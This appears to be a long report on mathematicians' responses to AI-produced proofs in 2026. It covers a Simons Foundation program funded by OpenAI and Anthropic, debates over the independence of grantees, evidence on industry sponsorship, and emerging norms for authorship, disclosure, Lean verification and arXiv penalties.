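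These three results need different kinds of readers. OpenAI had released a manuscript and a Lean formalization for the computer science result. On October 27, Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still had to check what the formal statement meant and that outsiders were examining the result. If the result held, researchers would have to revisit many arguments that rely on the hypothesis to show that a problem is too hard to solve quickly, but they would not get a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

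Matching the statement to the claim is harder in physics. Lean can check that a mathematical object has a given list of properties, but physicists have to judge whether an object with those properties is quantum chromodynamics. In November, a group of eminent physicists was still vetting OpenAI's work, Quanta Magazine reported.

A shepherd is responsible for getting a proof read. With 722 manuscripts online at once, twenty people might otherwise read the most famous one while nobody opens an obscure one with a better method. A shepherd knows who can follow the argument, and can divide the pages among those readers and ask the company for missing details.

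Doing this for every result would be difficult. With eight people per group, the 372 families would need nearly 3,000 places, and each group would need somebody respected enough to recruit the others. The approach makes more sense for a few dozen results picked by specialists. The Simons Foundation could pay for such groups, and mathematicians, rather than the company, could then choose the shepherds.

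### How far would $15 million go?

If the $15 million were divided equally, it would come to about $40,000 for each of the 372 families, or about $21,000 for each of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. A rough estimate puts the computing cost of finding an average result at $100 to $1,000, so $40,000 is 40 to 400 times as much.

These figures only illustrate the scale, because part of the $15 million is in-kind support and the program is not limited to the October 6 release. Nobody would want to spend the same amount on every family in the release, either.

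Still, the figures can be compared with the cost of people's time. The estimates below assume that the workshop has 23 participants, the limit for a Simons Symposium, and that travel and lodging cost $2,000 per person. They also assume that the postdoctoral researcher, a mathematician a few years past the doctorate, earns $70,000, that benefits add 30 percent to the salary, and that overhead adds 20 percent to the salary and benefits combined.

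| What the money buys | Estimated cost | Share that $40,000 covers | Number that $15 million in cash would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weeklong workshop | $46,000 | 87 percent | About 326 |
| One postdoctoral year | $109,000 | 37 percent, or about four and a half months | About 137 |

So the average family could have a slightly smaller workshop, or a young mathematician for one semester. That would be enough to find the main idea of many results and write a readable account of it, but far too little for the hardest ones. In May, nine specialists worked on a single proof that was fairly easy to digest.

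A better plan would leave most families to whoever is interested and concentrate on the rest. A hundred workshops and 50 postdoctoral years would cost about $10 million, which the foundation could afford only if about two-thirds of the $15 million were cash.

The workshop estimate also leaves out the participants' time. If each of the 23 participants costs an employer as much per week as the postdoctoral researcher, their time is worth another $48,000, more than the travel and lodging. Universities would cover this cost through the participants' regular salaries, and the participants would set aside their own research and their work with students for a week.

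## Can mathematicians accept the companies' support and stay independent?

Mathematicians can probably accept the companies' support and stay independent if the Simons Foundation keeps the companies out of grant decisions and grantees can publish whatever they conclude. The reported terms give the foundation control of the awards but leave most other protections undecided. Independence also matters more for a committee that writes rules for the company funding it than for a workshop on one proof.

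The main arguments on both sides predate the program, so they concern company support in general.

### The case for refusing

AI companies need several things that only mathematicians can give them. In August, on the day OpenAI announced its ten results, the Caltech doctoral student tasmin listed them in *Mathematicians need to act*: people to validate proofs, certify write-ups, use free subscriptions and take jobs, and the prestige of an admired subject. The student urged mathematicians to refuse all gifts and partnerships, including grants meant to "extract prestige from your scientific project".

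On this view, a company benefits even from a grant with no conditions. When a respected professor leads a workshop on an OpenAI proof, the participants learn mathematics, and OpenAI can point out that serious people are studying its work. Mathematicians who refuse the support withhold that endorsement. The same idea is behind the call by the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) to stop working with OpenAI.

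Support can also lead mathematicians to soften their criticism without being asked. Suppose a program grant pays a postdoctoral researcher to study a famous AI proof, and she finds little new in it. Because she needs another job within a year and hopes to keep her access to the company's best model, she might call the proof "surprising" when "routine" would be more accurate. Readers would not notice, because they could not compare her review with the one she would have written with other funding.

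Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, worries about who sets the field's goals. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he argued that the industry treats theorem proving as a step toward artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual work, while the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. He wanted the field to flourish "independently of the imperatives of the commercial AI market".

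Harris wrote four months before the program and did not discuss grants, but his concern applies to them. AI models are easiest to test on problems with a precise statement and a proof that a computer can check. If the money funds meetings on problems that models have solved, young researchers will choose to work on those problems. Someone spending ten years on a new theory that won't settle a famous conjecture may find it harder to get funding.

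An independent panel can only partly prevent this, because it can choose among AI-assisted results only after the AI labs have decided which problems to try and which results to release. The panel would need the freedom to fund work unrelated to the labs' latest announcements.

Dependence on the companies' tools is another risk, and one that a cash grant does not create. A team that builds its research around one company's model has to accept that company's prices, usage rules and schedule for retiring old models. The team also sends the company its unpublished ideas. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI could not completely rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

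Refusing the money works only if many people do it. A department that refuses alone loses a workshop, and the company can easily find another department. The Caltech student wanted mathematicians to decide together, and imagined a field in which 60 percent of researchers choose to use AI on a famous conjecture, much as astronomers pool money for a telescope. The student saw nothing wrong with that, even if they ended up in the other 40 percent. They objected mainly to companies making the decision for everyone.

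Public pressure has already changed one company's plans. On September 10, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticized it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026). The event was almost certainly the Mathathon. But the critics did not stop the research they objected to, and OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts less than four weeks later.

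### The case for accepting

The manuscripts are public, and somebody has to read them. AHM complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work, which is also a good reason for the company that did it to pay for the reading. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton compared the October 6 release to industrial pollution, and governments commonly make polluters pay for the cleanup.

One weakness of the program, compared with a pollution charge, is that it is voluntary. A government sets the amount a polluter must pay, and the polluter earns no gratitude for paying it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can take public credit for their commitment. A fee that rose with the number and difficulty of the released results would cover the cost more fairly and give the companies less influence.

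The supporters' best answer to worries about influence is that the Simons Foundation, not a company, chooses the grants. AGMAI, the unpaid group that advises AI labs, had asked for nonprofits to choose them. David Spergel, who heads the foundation, has said that mathematicians must lead discussions about AI in their field.

Helmut Hofer, a professor emeritus at the Institute for Advanced Study, warned in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (2026) that mathematicians who withdraw will lose influence over decisions that affect them. He argued that their absence would not stop the technology, and that companies, engineers and government agencies would choose the goals, then invite mathematicians to check results, formalize arguments and curate data. The essay appeared three days after the partners announced the program, but Hofer had submitted it on September 21, so it was not a response to the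 announcement.

He gave an example that Spergel had discussed at a summer meeting of the US National Academies. According to notes from the meeting, Japan joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program on AI for science, on the condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. Hofer concluded that such priorities are still negotiable, but somebody has to speak up for mathematics.

His warning also applies to parts of the program. One of the program's main purposes is to check AI-assisted results, which is the kind of work he feared mathematicians would get after others had made the important decisions. By his reasoning, the money for developing shared standards matters more than the money for checking manuscripts.

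Hofer makes a good case for taking part, but mathematicians can do so without taking money. AGMAI's members talk to the labs and accept no payment. Hairer, one of its nine members, thought it would be "very naïve" to expect the labs not to spin the group's statements for publicity, but he joined anyway. AGMAI then asked the labs to pay other people to study the labs' results. This division is sensible because people who judge the companies need more distance from them than people who explain a proof.

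Access to good models is another reason to accept. If a lab's employees can test an idea overnight on a model that a professor cannot use, they will probably reach many results first. The professor may also underestimate AI because she has only seen older models fail. Mathematicians who want to set rules for AI tools need to know what the tools can do.

Other donors could pay for access, but their money is limited. UCLA reported that the AI for Math Fund chose 29 of the 280 proposals it received for its first round. The trading firm XTX Markets had doubled its contribution because there were so many good applications. The fund also mainly supports new tools, so a group that wants to spend a month understanding an existing proof is not a typical applicant.

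Some critics distrust these donors too. An anonymous reader of Hofer's essay described a meeting of Renaissance Philanthropy, Axiom Math, the Simons Foundation and XTX Markets as "the capital leading math". The reader believed that all four were owned or sponsored by people invested in AI, and thought taking their money was only somewhat better than taking OpenAI's directly.

The program makes that distinction less clear, since OpenAI's money will now reach mathematicians through the Simons Foundation. But a rule against all money connected to technology or finance would exclude much of what mathematicians already use. The Simons Foundation helps fund arXiv and pays for academic and nonprofit researchers across the United States to use the algebra software Magma, and few mathematicians would want to give up both.

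The two sides also disagree about how much the companies need mathematicians. Events since August suggest that the companies need them less for checking proofs. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after its release. Yet OpenAI asked outside experts to organize the study of its October 26 results. Mathematicians decide whether a theorem matters to their field, even when a computer can confirm that it is true. That judgment is what they most need to protect if they accept the money, and refusing to give it is their strongest leverage.

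### What the Harvard summit recommended

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications on October 22 and 23, a week after the announcement. One of their five working groups discussed collaboration between academia and AI labs, and another discussed open-source tools.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends "sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematics community" among universities, companies and government agencies to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. The summit's participants wanted these partnerships to put people first, especially students and other trainees, and to keep humans in charge of the direction of mathematics.

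The report also urges departments to make it easier for faculty and students to move between universities and other employers. It suggests flexible leave, joint appointments and regular internships. Universities need mathematicians who have spent a year at an AI company, because they would know how the company chooses problems, how often its models fail and what it leaves out of its announcements.

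But such arrangements also create conflicts of interest. A professor with a joint appointment at Anthropic should not decide whether proofs from Anthropic or OpenAI deserve a grant. A department that places five students a year as interns has a reason to avoid criticizing the company that takes them. The Caltech student opposed internships for a different reason, arguing that the companies depend on mathematicians' work and that mathematicians can choose to withhold it. If universities follow the summit's advice, they will need clear rules on when faculty and departments must disclose these ties and stay out of related decisions.

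The summit also recommended that mathematicians keep opportunities to contribute without AI tools, and that the profession value the expertise gained from finding a proof independently, even when an AI model has produced an overlapping result. This would help people who refuse to work with the companies, because a young mathematician can turn down their support more easily if hiring committees don't hold the refusal against her.

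Some of the summit's participants came from industry, so the summit was not neutral on whether to work with industry. But its condition that mathematicians guide the partnerships is close to what AGMAI asked for and what Spergel promised.

### What sponsorship did in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors influence research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It appeared in the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of systematic reviews in medicine.

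| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favored the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favored the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, the first ratio would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did. Companies may get some of these extra favorable results by sponsoring studies of their most promising products. But that would not explain why sponsored studies were less likely than independent ones to draw conclusions that matched their results.

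The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). So a study can pass the usual checks and still favor its sponsor. For example, the sponsor might compare a new drug with a weak alternative, or the authors might describe a small benefit too enthusiastically.

Sponsors can also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Alice Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this problem, mostly in health research. Nineteen compared research topics by source of funding and showed that industry tends to favor work on things it can sell. Seven others used internal company documents to show how industries had promoted research topics that supported their legal and political positions.

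There is less evidence about technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, used public information to examine the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be determined had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared the industry's strategy with that of tobacco companies, which had paid for research to improve their image and influence debate. It did not establish whether the funding changed what the professors found or wrote.

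Mathematics has better protection against false results than medicine. If OpenAI pays for a workshop and the participants formalize a theorem in Lean, a rival can download the code and check it, and the funding has no effect on whether it passes. In a drug trial, readers may have to trust patient data they can't see, and the company paying for the trial can skew the result by choosing a convenient comparison.

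Lean does not protect mathematicians' judgments about a theorem, such as whether its proof contains a new idea, whose earlier work it uses and whether a student should spend a year on it. Early readers, who were free to say what they thought, gave very different verdicts on OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. If OpenAI had paid for any of those verdicts, other mathematicians would have had a reason to discount it, even if the payment had not influenced it.

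The medical finding about conclusions that do not match results is therefore the most relevant to mathematics. Sponsors could also influence the choice of topics, as Fabbri's evidence suggests, because Lean cannot be used to judge which theorems are worth proving. But these effects may be smaller in the program than in medicine. Drug companies often design and run the studies they pay for, whereas here a foundation is an intermediary between the companies and the grantees. How much this arrangement limits the companies' influence depends on the safeguards.

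### Which safeguards are documented

| Safeguard | Covered by the reported terms? |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit manages and awards the support | Yes |
| Mathematicians can propose projects through an open call | Yes, for part of the support |
| Rules on who may judge proposals | No |
| A ban on companies vetoing or choosing projects | No |
| Guaranteed access to models for the length of a grant | No |
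| Limits on what companies can do with grantees' data | No |
| A right to publish criticism of the companies | No |

The partners' agreement or future grant contracts may contain safeguards that are missing from the reported terms. The foundation could answer most of these questions by publishing the relevant clauses.

The foundation relies on its scientific staff, an advisory board and outside experts to judge proposals for its regular grants to institutes. This is a good model if it excludes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, their paid consultants and people who own shares in either company. Reviewers would also have a less obvious conflict if their own institute applied. AGMAI lists members at the Institute for Advanced Study and at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, the kinds of institutes that could apply for a grant. Those members could advise on general policy, but they should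 not judge their own institutes' proposals.

The foundation may struggle to find enough experts with no ties to the AI companies. In some fields, only a few dozen people can follow a proof, and a company may already have employed or consulted several of them. The foundation could let these specialists answer technical questions and leave the decision to mathematicians who have no such ties.

**Control over projects.** Donors normally set the general purpose of their gifts, as OpenAI did on October 6 when it promised to fund workshops on major AI results. It would be more worrying if a company could reject a workshop because the organizer had criticized it, or reserve money for its own most famous proofs. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI, as well as the foundation, would give more information about the planned workshops. That may only be publicity, but it is unclear how much the company will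 help plan them.

The payment schedule also affects independence. If OpenAI transfers all $5 million at the start, it has little power over later choices. If it pays each year, it could stop after a year of unwelcome criticism, and the foundation might become cautious even if OpenAI never threatens to stop. The foundation could prevent this by publishing a schedule that the companies cannot change.

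The companies keep more control over in-kind support than over cash they have already paid. A company can stop offering a model, reduce the computing allowance or change its terms during a project. According to Stenlund, OpenAI will provide models and computing to researchers the foundation supports, but the reported terms do not include a duration. OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech event shows that a company can reverse its support quickly, although OpenAI's critics wanted it to withdraw.

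A grant should guarantee access to a company's model until the project ends, and provide money for another model if the company withdraws that access. Grantees should be free to use competitors' models and models they can download and run themselves. The foundation's arrangement for Magma is a useful precedent for wider access. It covers all academic and nonprofit researchers in the country, so they can use the software without winning a grant or staying on good terms with a donor.

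Grantees also need a written promise that the companies will not train models on their unpublished work or share it with staff who work on the same problems. Without one, some mathematicians may reasonably refuse to enter a promising idea into a company's tool, given the dispute over Codex.

Grant contracts should let researchers publish negative findings without showing them to the companies first. A team should be able to say publicly that a celebrated proof contains little new or uses someone else's method without credit. Access to an internal model may make this harder, since a company might ask grantees to keep details about the model secret. The contract should limit that secrecy to technical information and state that grantees may discuss the model's errors and failures.

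AGMAI is a good standard for comparison. Its members accept no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality, and twelve days after the companies announced their support, it publicly objected to OpenAI's delay of a release. The program has not been tested by a grantee criticizing a company, because it had announced no grantees by early December.

### The foundation and Quanta Magazine

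The Simons Foundation also publishes Quanta Magazine, one of the most important sources of news about AI and mathematics. On September 11, five weeks before the partners announced the program, the magazine started a weekly column, *Transformation*, written by Konstantin Kakaes, who had already covered the subject for more than a year. The foundation's *Quanta Magazine Launches Weekly Dispatch to Cover How AI Is Changing Math* (2026) describes Quanta as editorially independent.

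That independence matters more now that the foundation has partnered with two companies Quanta covers. If the magazine investigated how the foundation spent the $15 million, it would be reporting on its own publisher. Skeptical readers might also wonder whether the partnership had influenced any praise the magazine gave an OpenAI proof.

Quanta's coverage so far gives little reason for suspicion. Its report on Navier–Stokes described the earlier human work behind OpenAI's proof, and *Transformation* gave a lower figure than other reports did for the share of October results that had Lean proofs. But two examples cannot show how editors would treat a story that embarrassed the foundation.

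Quanta often adds a note when a researcher in an article has received money from the foundation. Articles about OpenAI's or Anthropic's mathematics now need a similar note about the partnership, even when they do not mention the program.

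## What standards for using AI in mathematics are taking shape?

Mathematicians have already drafted several sets of standards for using AI. Most agree that humans must answer for every published proof and that authors should disclose how they used AI. They disagree about who may sign a proof that a model wrote, how detailed a disclosure should be, and how much credit anyone deserves for a result that took little effort to find. Publishers, repositories, employers and funders can enforce rules on people who depend on them, but none of them controls what an AI lab posts on its own website.

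### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. Over the next eight months, a working group of 16 wrote the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). One of the 16, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text.

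The group published it on June 2, 2026, 13 days after OpenAI announced its unit-distance proof. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main global organization for mathematics, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The group asked individual mathematicians to include a section in each paper on the tools and computing they used. Human authors should take all responsibility for correctness and citations, and only humans should get credit. Because model output often omits the source of an idea, authors should search for it and say in the paper if they cannot find it. The group also suggested using a smaller or non-proprietary system where one would do, even if it takes longer.

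The group says professional societies should lead in setting rules for publishing and reviewing, and should insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed venues. It also wants the societies to give mathematicians who work with companies access to lawyers, because a professor negotiating with an AI lab is usually the weaker party. It asks funders to consider the declaration's values when they evaluate such collaborations, and governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal protections and pay for public computing. Collaborations with industry should meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, the group says, and the people involved should be free to criticize company policy.

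Two of these recommendations bear directly on the program. The group called for laboratories that study automated mathematics without industry funding, so the companies' share of the $15 million cannot pay for them. But the Simons Foundation could easily follow the group's advice to funders when it chooses grantees.

Some of the advice soon became outdated. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the group warned governments that companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That incentive remains, but a government that concluded from the warning that AI could not solve hard problems would have been badly wrong by September. The suggestion to consult mathematicians remains more useful, since even specialists disagreed about how original the October proofs were.

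### The two Harvard summits

The Harvard meetings dealt with the more practical question of how departments should train, hire and promote people. On September 17 and 18, 24 mathematicians met to discuss doctoral programs and heard from a panel of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department. All 24 worked at universities in the United States or Canada, so countries with differently structured doctoral programs may need to adapt the advice.

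The October summit, which also discussed working with AI labs, went further on careers. According to the Harvard CMSA report, mathematicians have for decades judged each other mainly by the theorems they prove. The participants wanted to give credit for much more, including good questions and conjectures, formalization work, upkeep of shared resources, and new ways of using AI. They singled out exposition that simplifies an argument or reveals new structure. They also said that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution.

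The program will need this change to succeed. If hiring committees count only new theorems, a postdoctoral researcher who spends a grant-funded year explaining one of OpenAI's proofs would have been better off refusing the grant.

The participants wanted deep expertise to remain central to hiring but suggested new ways to show it, such as explanatory videos and statements about communication. They also made the unusual suggestion that departments might, for now, accept research statements that leave out future research, presumably because a model could solve an applicant's chosen problem before the job starts.

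*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposed judging candidates and students more by talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. Etingof and Gerovitch no longer considered papers alone decisive evidence of ability, since a model can produce a decent result within an hour. An oral examination can show whether a student understands her own thesis, but it takes an examiner much longer than counting papers. The October participants acknowledged that many of their own changes would also temporarily add to faculty workloads.

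In May, Etingof (2026) gave students a standard that fits this approach in *Use of AI in mathematical research*. He said they should check and understand all AI output that goes into a paper, rewrite it in their own words and be able to explain any part of it on the spot. He compared using AI for exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle, and advised beginners to try a problem themselves first or to ask a model for hints.

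Etingof wrote in the guide that his advice would quickly go out of date, and some of it has. He told students to take any AI proof of an open problem "with a large grain of salt" and never treat it as a final result. Six months later, models were producing such proofs with every step checked in Lean. His reason for doing exercises by hand should last, because it does not depend on how good the models are.

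### Who may sign a proof that a model wrote?

Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Both practices conflict with the Leiden Declaration.

When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it argued that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and genuine human work. Michael Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, quoted this argument in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. He called it a blatant contradiction of the declaration, for which OpenAI had just expressed respect. Another member of the working group told him privately that it was clever of the company to take "all responsibility and no credit".

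OpenAI's argument is strong when a model finds a proof from a single prompt. If the paper listed a human author, readers, and perhaps a hiring committee, would wrongly credit that person with the idea for the proof.

The main argument for human authors is accountability. One of Harris's readers wrote that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that blaming software has no effect on it. The reader argued that a company that wants credit for what its models do well should also accept liability for the harm they do. Another reader proposed letting AI be a co-author, because the human authors already have to answer for the whole paper. This would work well if the human authors understand the proof, but badly if they only asked the question.

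In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics argued that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof's 17 million lines of code or be responsible for them, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The second objection is weak, because several independent checks confirmed the proof within a day. The first is better, because a mathematician can trust the checker and vouch for the theorem without being able to explain why it is true.

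Harris regards authorship as a political decision about how a community wants to organize itself. In *mathematics is not rational really*, published in Silicon Reckoner, he gave examples from particle physics, where experiments can involve hundreds of people. In 1988, before taking any measurements, a collaboration at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on every physics paper, but its engineers only on the first. Other experiments chose different rules. Mathematicians can also choose their own rules, but they need reasons to prefer one to another.

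Participants at the October summit borrowed a possible solution from the laboratory sciences. A paper by a larger group could list who did the investigation, validation, writing and so on. If the roles are unclear, all the authors should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it. An AI-assisted paper could use the same format to say that a model found the proof, one person checked it and another rewrote it. That would meet OpenAI's demand for honesty, and readers would still have a human to question.

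In May, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, distinguished between internal and released models. OpenAI could claim authorship of a proof by its internal model, but a released model is a tool, so someone who uses one to solve a problem should just disclose its role and not have to add the company as a co-author, even if it took one prompt. This is practical, but authorship would then depend on when a company releases a product, and the person who typed the prompt would get sole credit for a proof they may not understand.

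Some publishers already prohibit listing AI as an author. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. It also prohibits collective authorship. These rules exclude both Claude and OpenAI as authors, and Harris pointed out that OpenAI would have to name people to publish its August results in an ACM journal. According to Etingof, many journals also disallow AI co-authors.

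### What should authors disclose?

Disclosure is less controversial, and mathematicians have taken it up quickly. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, Abrishami (2026) found that 25 percent of math preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4 percent in April. Six percent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the Ghent mathematician De Bie (2026) went through by hand all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv between September 14 and 18 in two fields close to his own, classical analysis and representation theory.

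| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9 percent |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9 percent |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3 percent |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9 percent |

About 40 percent of the papers therefore acknowledged some use of AI. By late November, Quanta Magazine put the share of new mathematics papers that disclosed AI contributions at about half. These counts cover different fields and may use different definitions, so the exact growth since August is uncertain, but the rise since April is far too large to be sampling error. The counts also include only AI use that authors disclosed, so some of the increase could come from authors who were already using AI and became more willing to say so.

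If a paper has no statement about AI use, readers can't tell whether its authors used none or didn't disclose it. So De Bie wants authors who did not use AI to say so. He wants those who used it for mathematics to name the model, the theorems or lemmas they used it on, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. He also thinks authors should always disclose money or priority access from AI companies. Under that rule, anyone who gets Claude credits or access to an OpenAI model through the program would have to mention it in the resulting papers.

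Others want less detail. Guo (2026) proposed in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that authors describe what AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a particular product. Some of the authors De Bie contacted also refused to name their model. They have a point, since thousands of papers that praise a product by name give its maker free publicity. A description of what AI did is usually enough for a referee to decide which steps to check most carefully. The model's name is more useful for reproducing the work or following what the models can do, and AGMAI asked AI labs to include the name with their own results.

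Kretschmer (2026) argued in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed statements of AI use. He wanted academics to treat disclosure as part of the research instead of an extra chore. In his own statement, he said he had used a model to check facts, search for legal precedents, remember words and help with the bibliography, but had written all the text himself.

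Evidence from other fields suggests that requiring disclosure of AI use may not achieve much. He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals across the sciences and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure, yet the use of AI writing tools grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without. Physics World reported that the study also found that only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using such tools.

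That is one paper in a thousand, compared with about two in five in De Bie's sample. The comparison is rough, because many scientists probably consider help with English too minor to mention, while a mathematician who got a proof from a model has something important to disclose. But mathematicians reached this rate before the largest publishers required disclosure, so expectations among colleagues may matter more than rules. De Bie wrote politely to the mathematicians, and 33 had replied by the time he published his results. Several promised to add a statement.

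### Can a Lean check replace a referee?

A Lean check is now better evidence that a proof is correct than a referee's report, and it is becoming easy to get. According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Buzzard predicted in September that AI would soon formalize new research "on the fly". By November, Axiom Math had formalized both the Stacks Project, a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry, and the Weil conjectures, famous theorems about counting the solutions of equations.

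In June, Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. An editor who asked for a Lean file with every AI-generated proof could reject many bad submissions without sending them to a referee.

But referees also judge whether a result is new, whether the paper cites the right people, and whether anyone would want to read it. In a remark included in Etingof's guide, Paul Seidel compared an AI proof to "a revelation beamed on us from an alien civilization". Seidel thought that whoever publishes such a proof has to connect it with what mathematicians already know by giving talks and answering questions, which posting it on arXiv doesn't accomplish.

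The Leiden group and the October summit both treated formal proof as a supplement. The Leiden group suggested that journals could require formal verification where appropriate, along with a human description of the central arguments. The summit's participants wanted experts in each subject to guide how formal libraries are built, so that others can reuse the definitions. They added that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI checking.

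Requiring Lean for every paper would be a mistake for now. In fields whose basic objects are missing from Lean's library, mathematicians without access to good models would have to write many definitions by hand. The requirement makes most sense for AI-generated proofs, because the people who produce them already have the tools.

Mathematicians disagree about where AI results should appear. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) presented a website where mathematicians could openly examine, correct, attribute and eventually validate such results. He did not think the existing publication system was designed for what may be coming. The October participants also supported repositories for AI-generated results and said such work deserves as much credit as traditional research. The Leiden group insisted on peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, and allowed informal channels only a supporting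 role.

The two approaches are compatible if results go to a forum first and the best ones then go to a journal. They conflict when a hiring committee has to decide whether a result that appeared only on the forum counts as a publication.

### Does it matter who was first?

Two groups working on quantum cryptography learned how easily researchers can now lose sole credit for proving a result first. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, sent a new proof to his friend Yao-Ting Lin in Santa Barbara. Before Lin could read it, he heard about another proof of the same result in a meeting with his adviser. AI had helped with both proofs. Lin wrote back, "We are definitely living in strange times." According to Scientific American, researchers submitted two papers to arXiv that day.

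If two people can get the same proof from similar models, posting it an hour earlier shows little about a person's ability. The October participants therefore wanted the field to stop giving the most credit for the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with little work. They also suggested that a paper that uses a theorem should cite whichever source will help the reader most, which may be a later exposition.

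Etingof and Gerovitch expect an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records to end. They want mathematicians to value understanding, judgment and communication instead.

Crediting whoever reached a result first has advantages that these proposals could lose. A date is easy to verify, even for someone outside the field, and the prospect of credit encourages people to publish. The Leiden group counted attribution to specific authors among the values that support merit-based standards. If committees stop relying on who was first, they will have to judge the quality of an explanation or the depth of someone's knowledge, which is more relevant but leaves more room for favoritism.

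The proposed standards conflict most sharply over work that AI could have done. Guo would exclude from a paper's human contribution anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. That is nearly the opposite of the October summit's advice to value independent proofs even when they overlap with AI work.

A student might spend two years proving a theorem that a model could prove overnight. Guo would give her credit for choosing the problem or for an original way of looking at it, but not for the proof. The summit's participants would also value what she learned. Their approach is better for hiring, because a department is choosing a person who will teach and do research for decades. Guo's is more useful to a journal deciding what a paper adds. His standard also changes whenever the models improve, so a proof might stop deserving credit while the student is still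 working on it.

Guo's approach would also disadvantage people who avoid AI, since they would do by hand much of the work his rule subtracts. Etingof and Gerovitch, like the October summit, want the profession to accommodate the choice to avoid AI.

### Who could make a standard binding?

| Body | Position | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Authors answer for everything they post, however they produced it | A one-year ban, then peer review before any new posting |
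| ACM | Every author is an identifiable, responsible human | Refusing the paper |
| Springer | An AI statement with every new submission, by the end of 2026 | Refusing the paper |
| Leiden working group | Disclosure, human authorship and peer review | None of its own |
| Harvard summits | Broader credit, with formal proof as a supplement | None, unless departments adopt the advice |
| Simons Foundation | No AI standards announced for the program | Conditions on grants |

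arXiv has the toughest published penalty. Authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and arXiv will ban them for a year if there is incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what a model wrote. After that, according to the wording that FlowingData (2026) reproduced, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. The evidence could be a reference to a paper that does not exist or, as CERN Courier (2026) reported, a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

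heise reported that arXiv would become an independent nonprofit on July 1, after years as mainly a Cornell project. Nearly every mathematician uses arXiv, so a ban is a serious punishment, but in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts doubted that arXiv could police the rule at scale. The penalty also targets visible carelessness, so it doesn't catch an author who posts a correct AI proof with real references but doesn't understand it.

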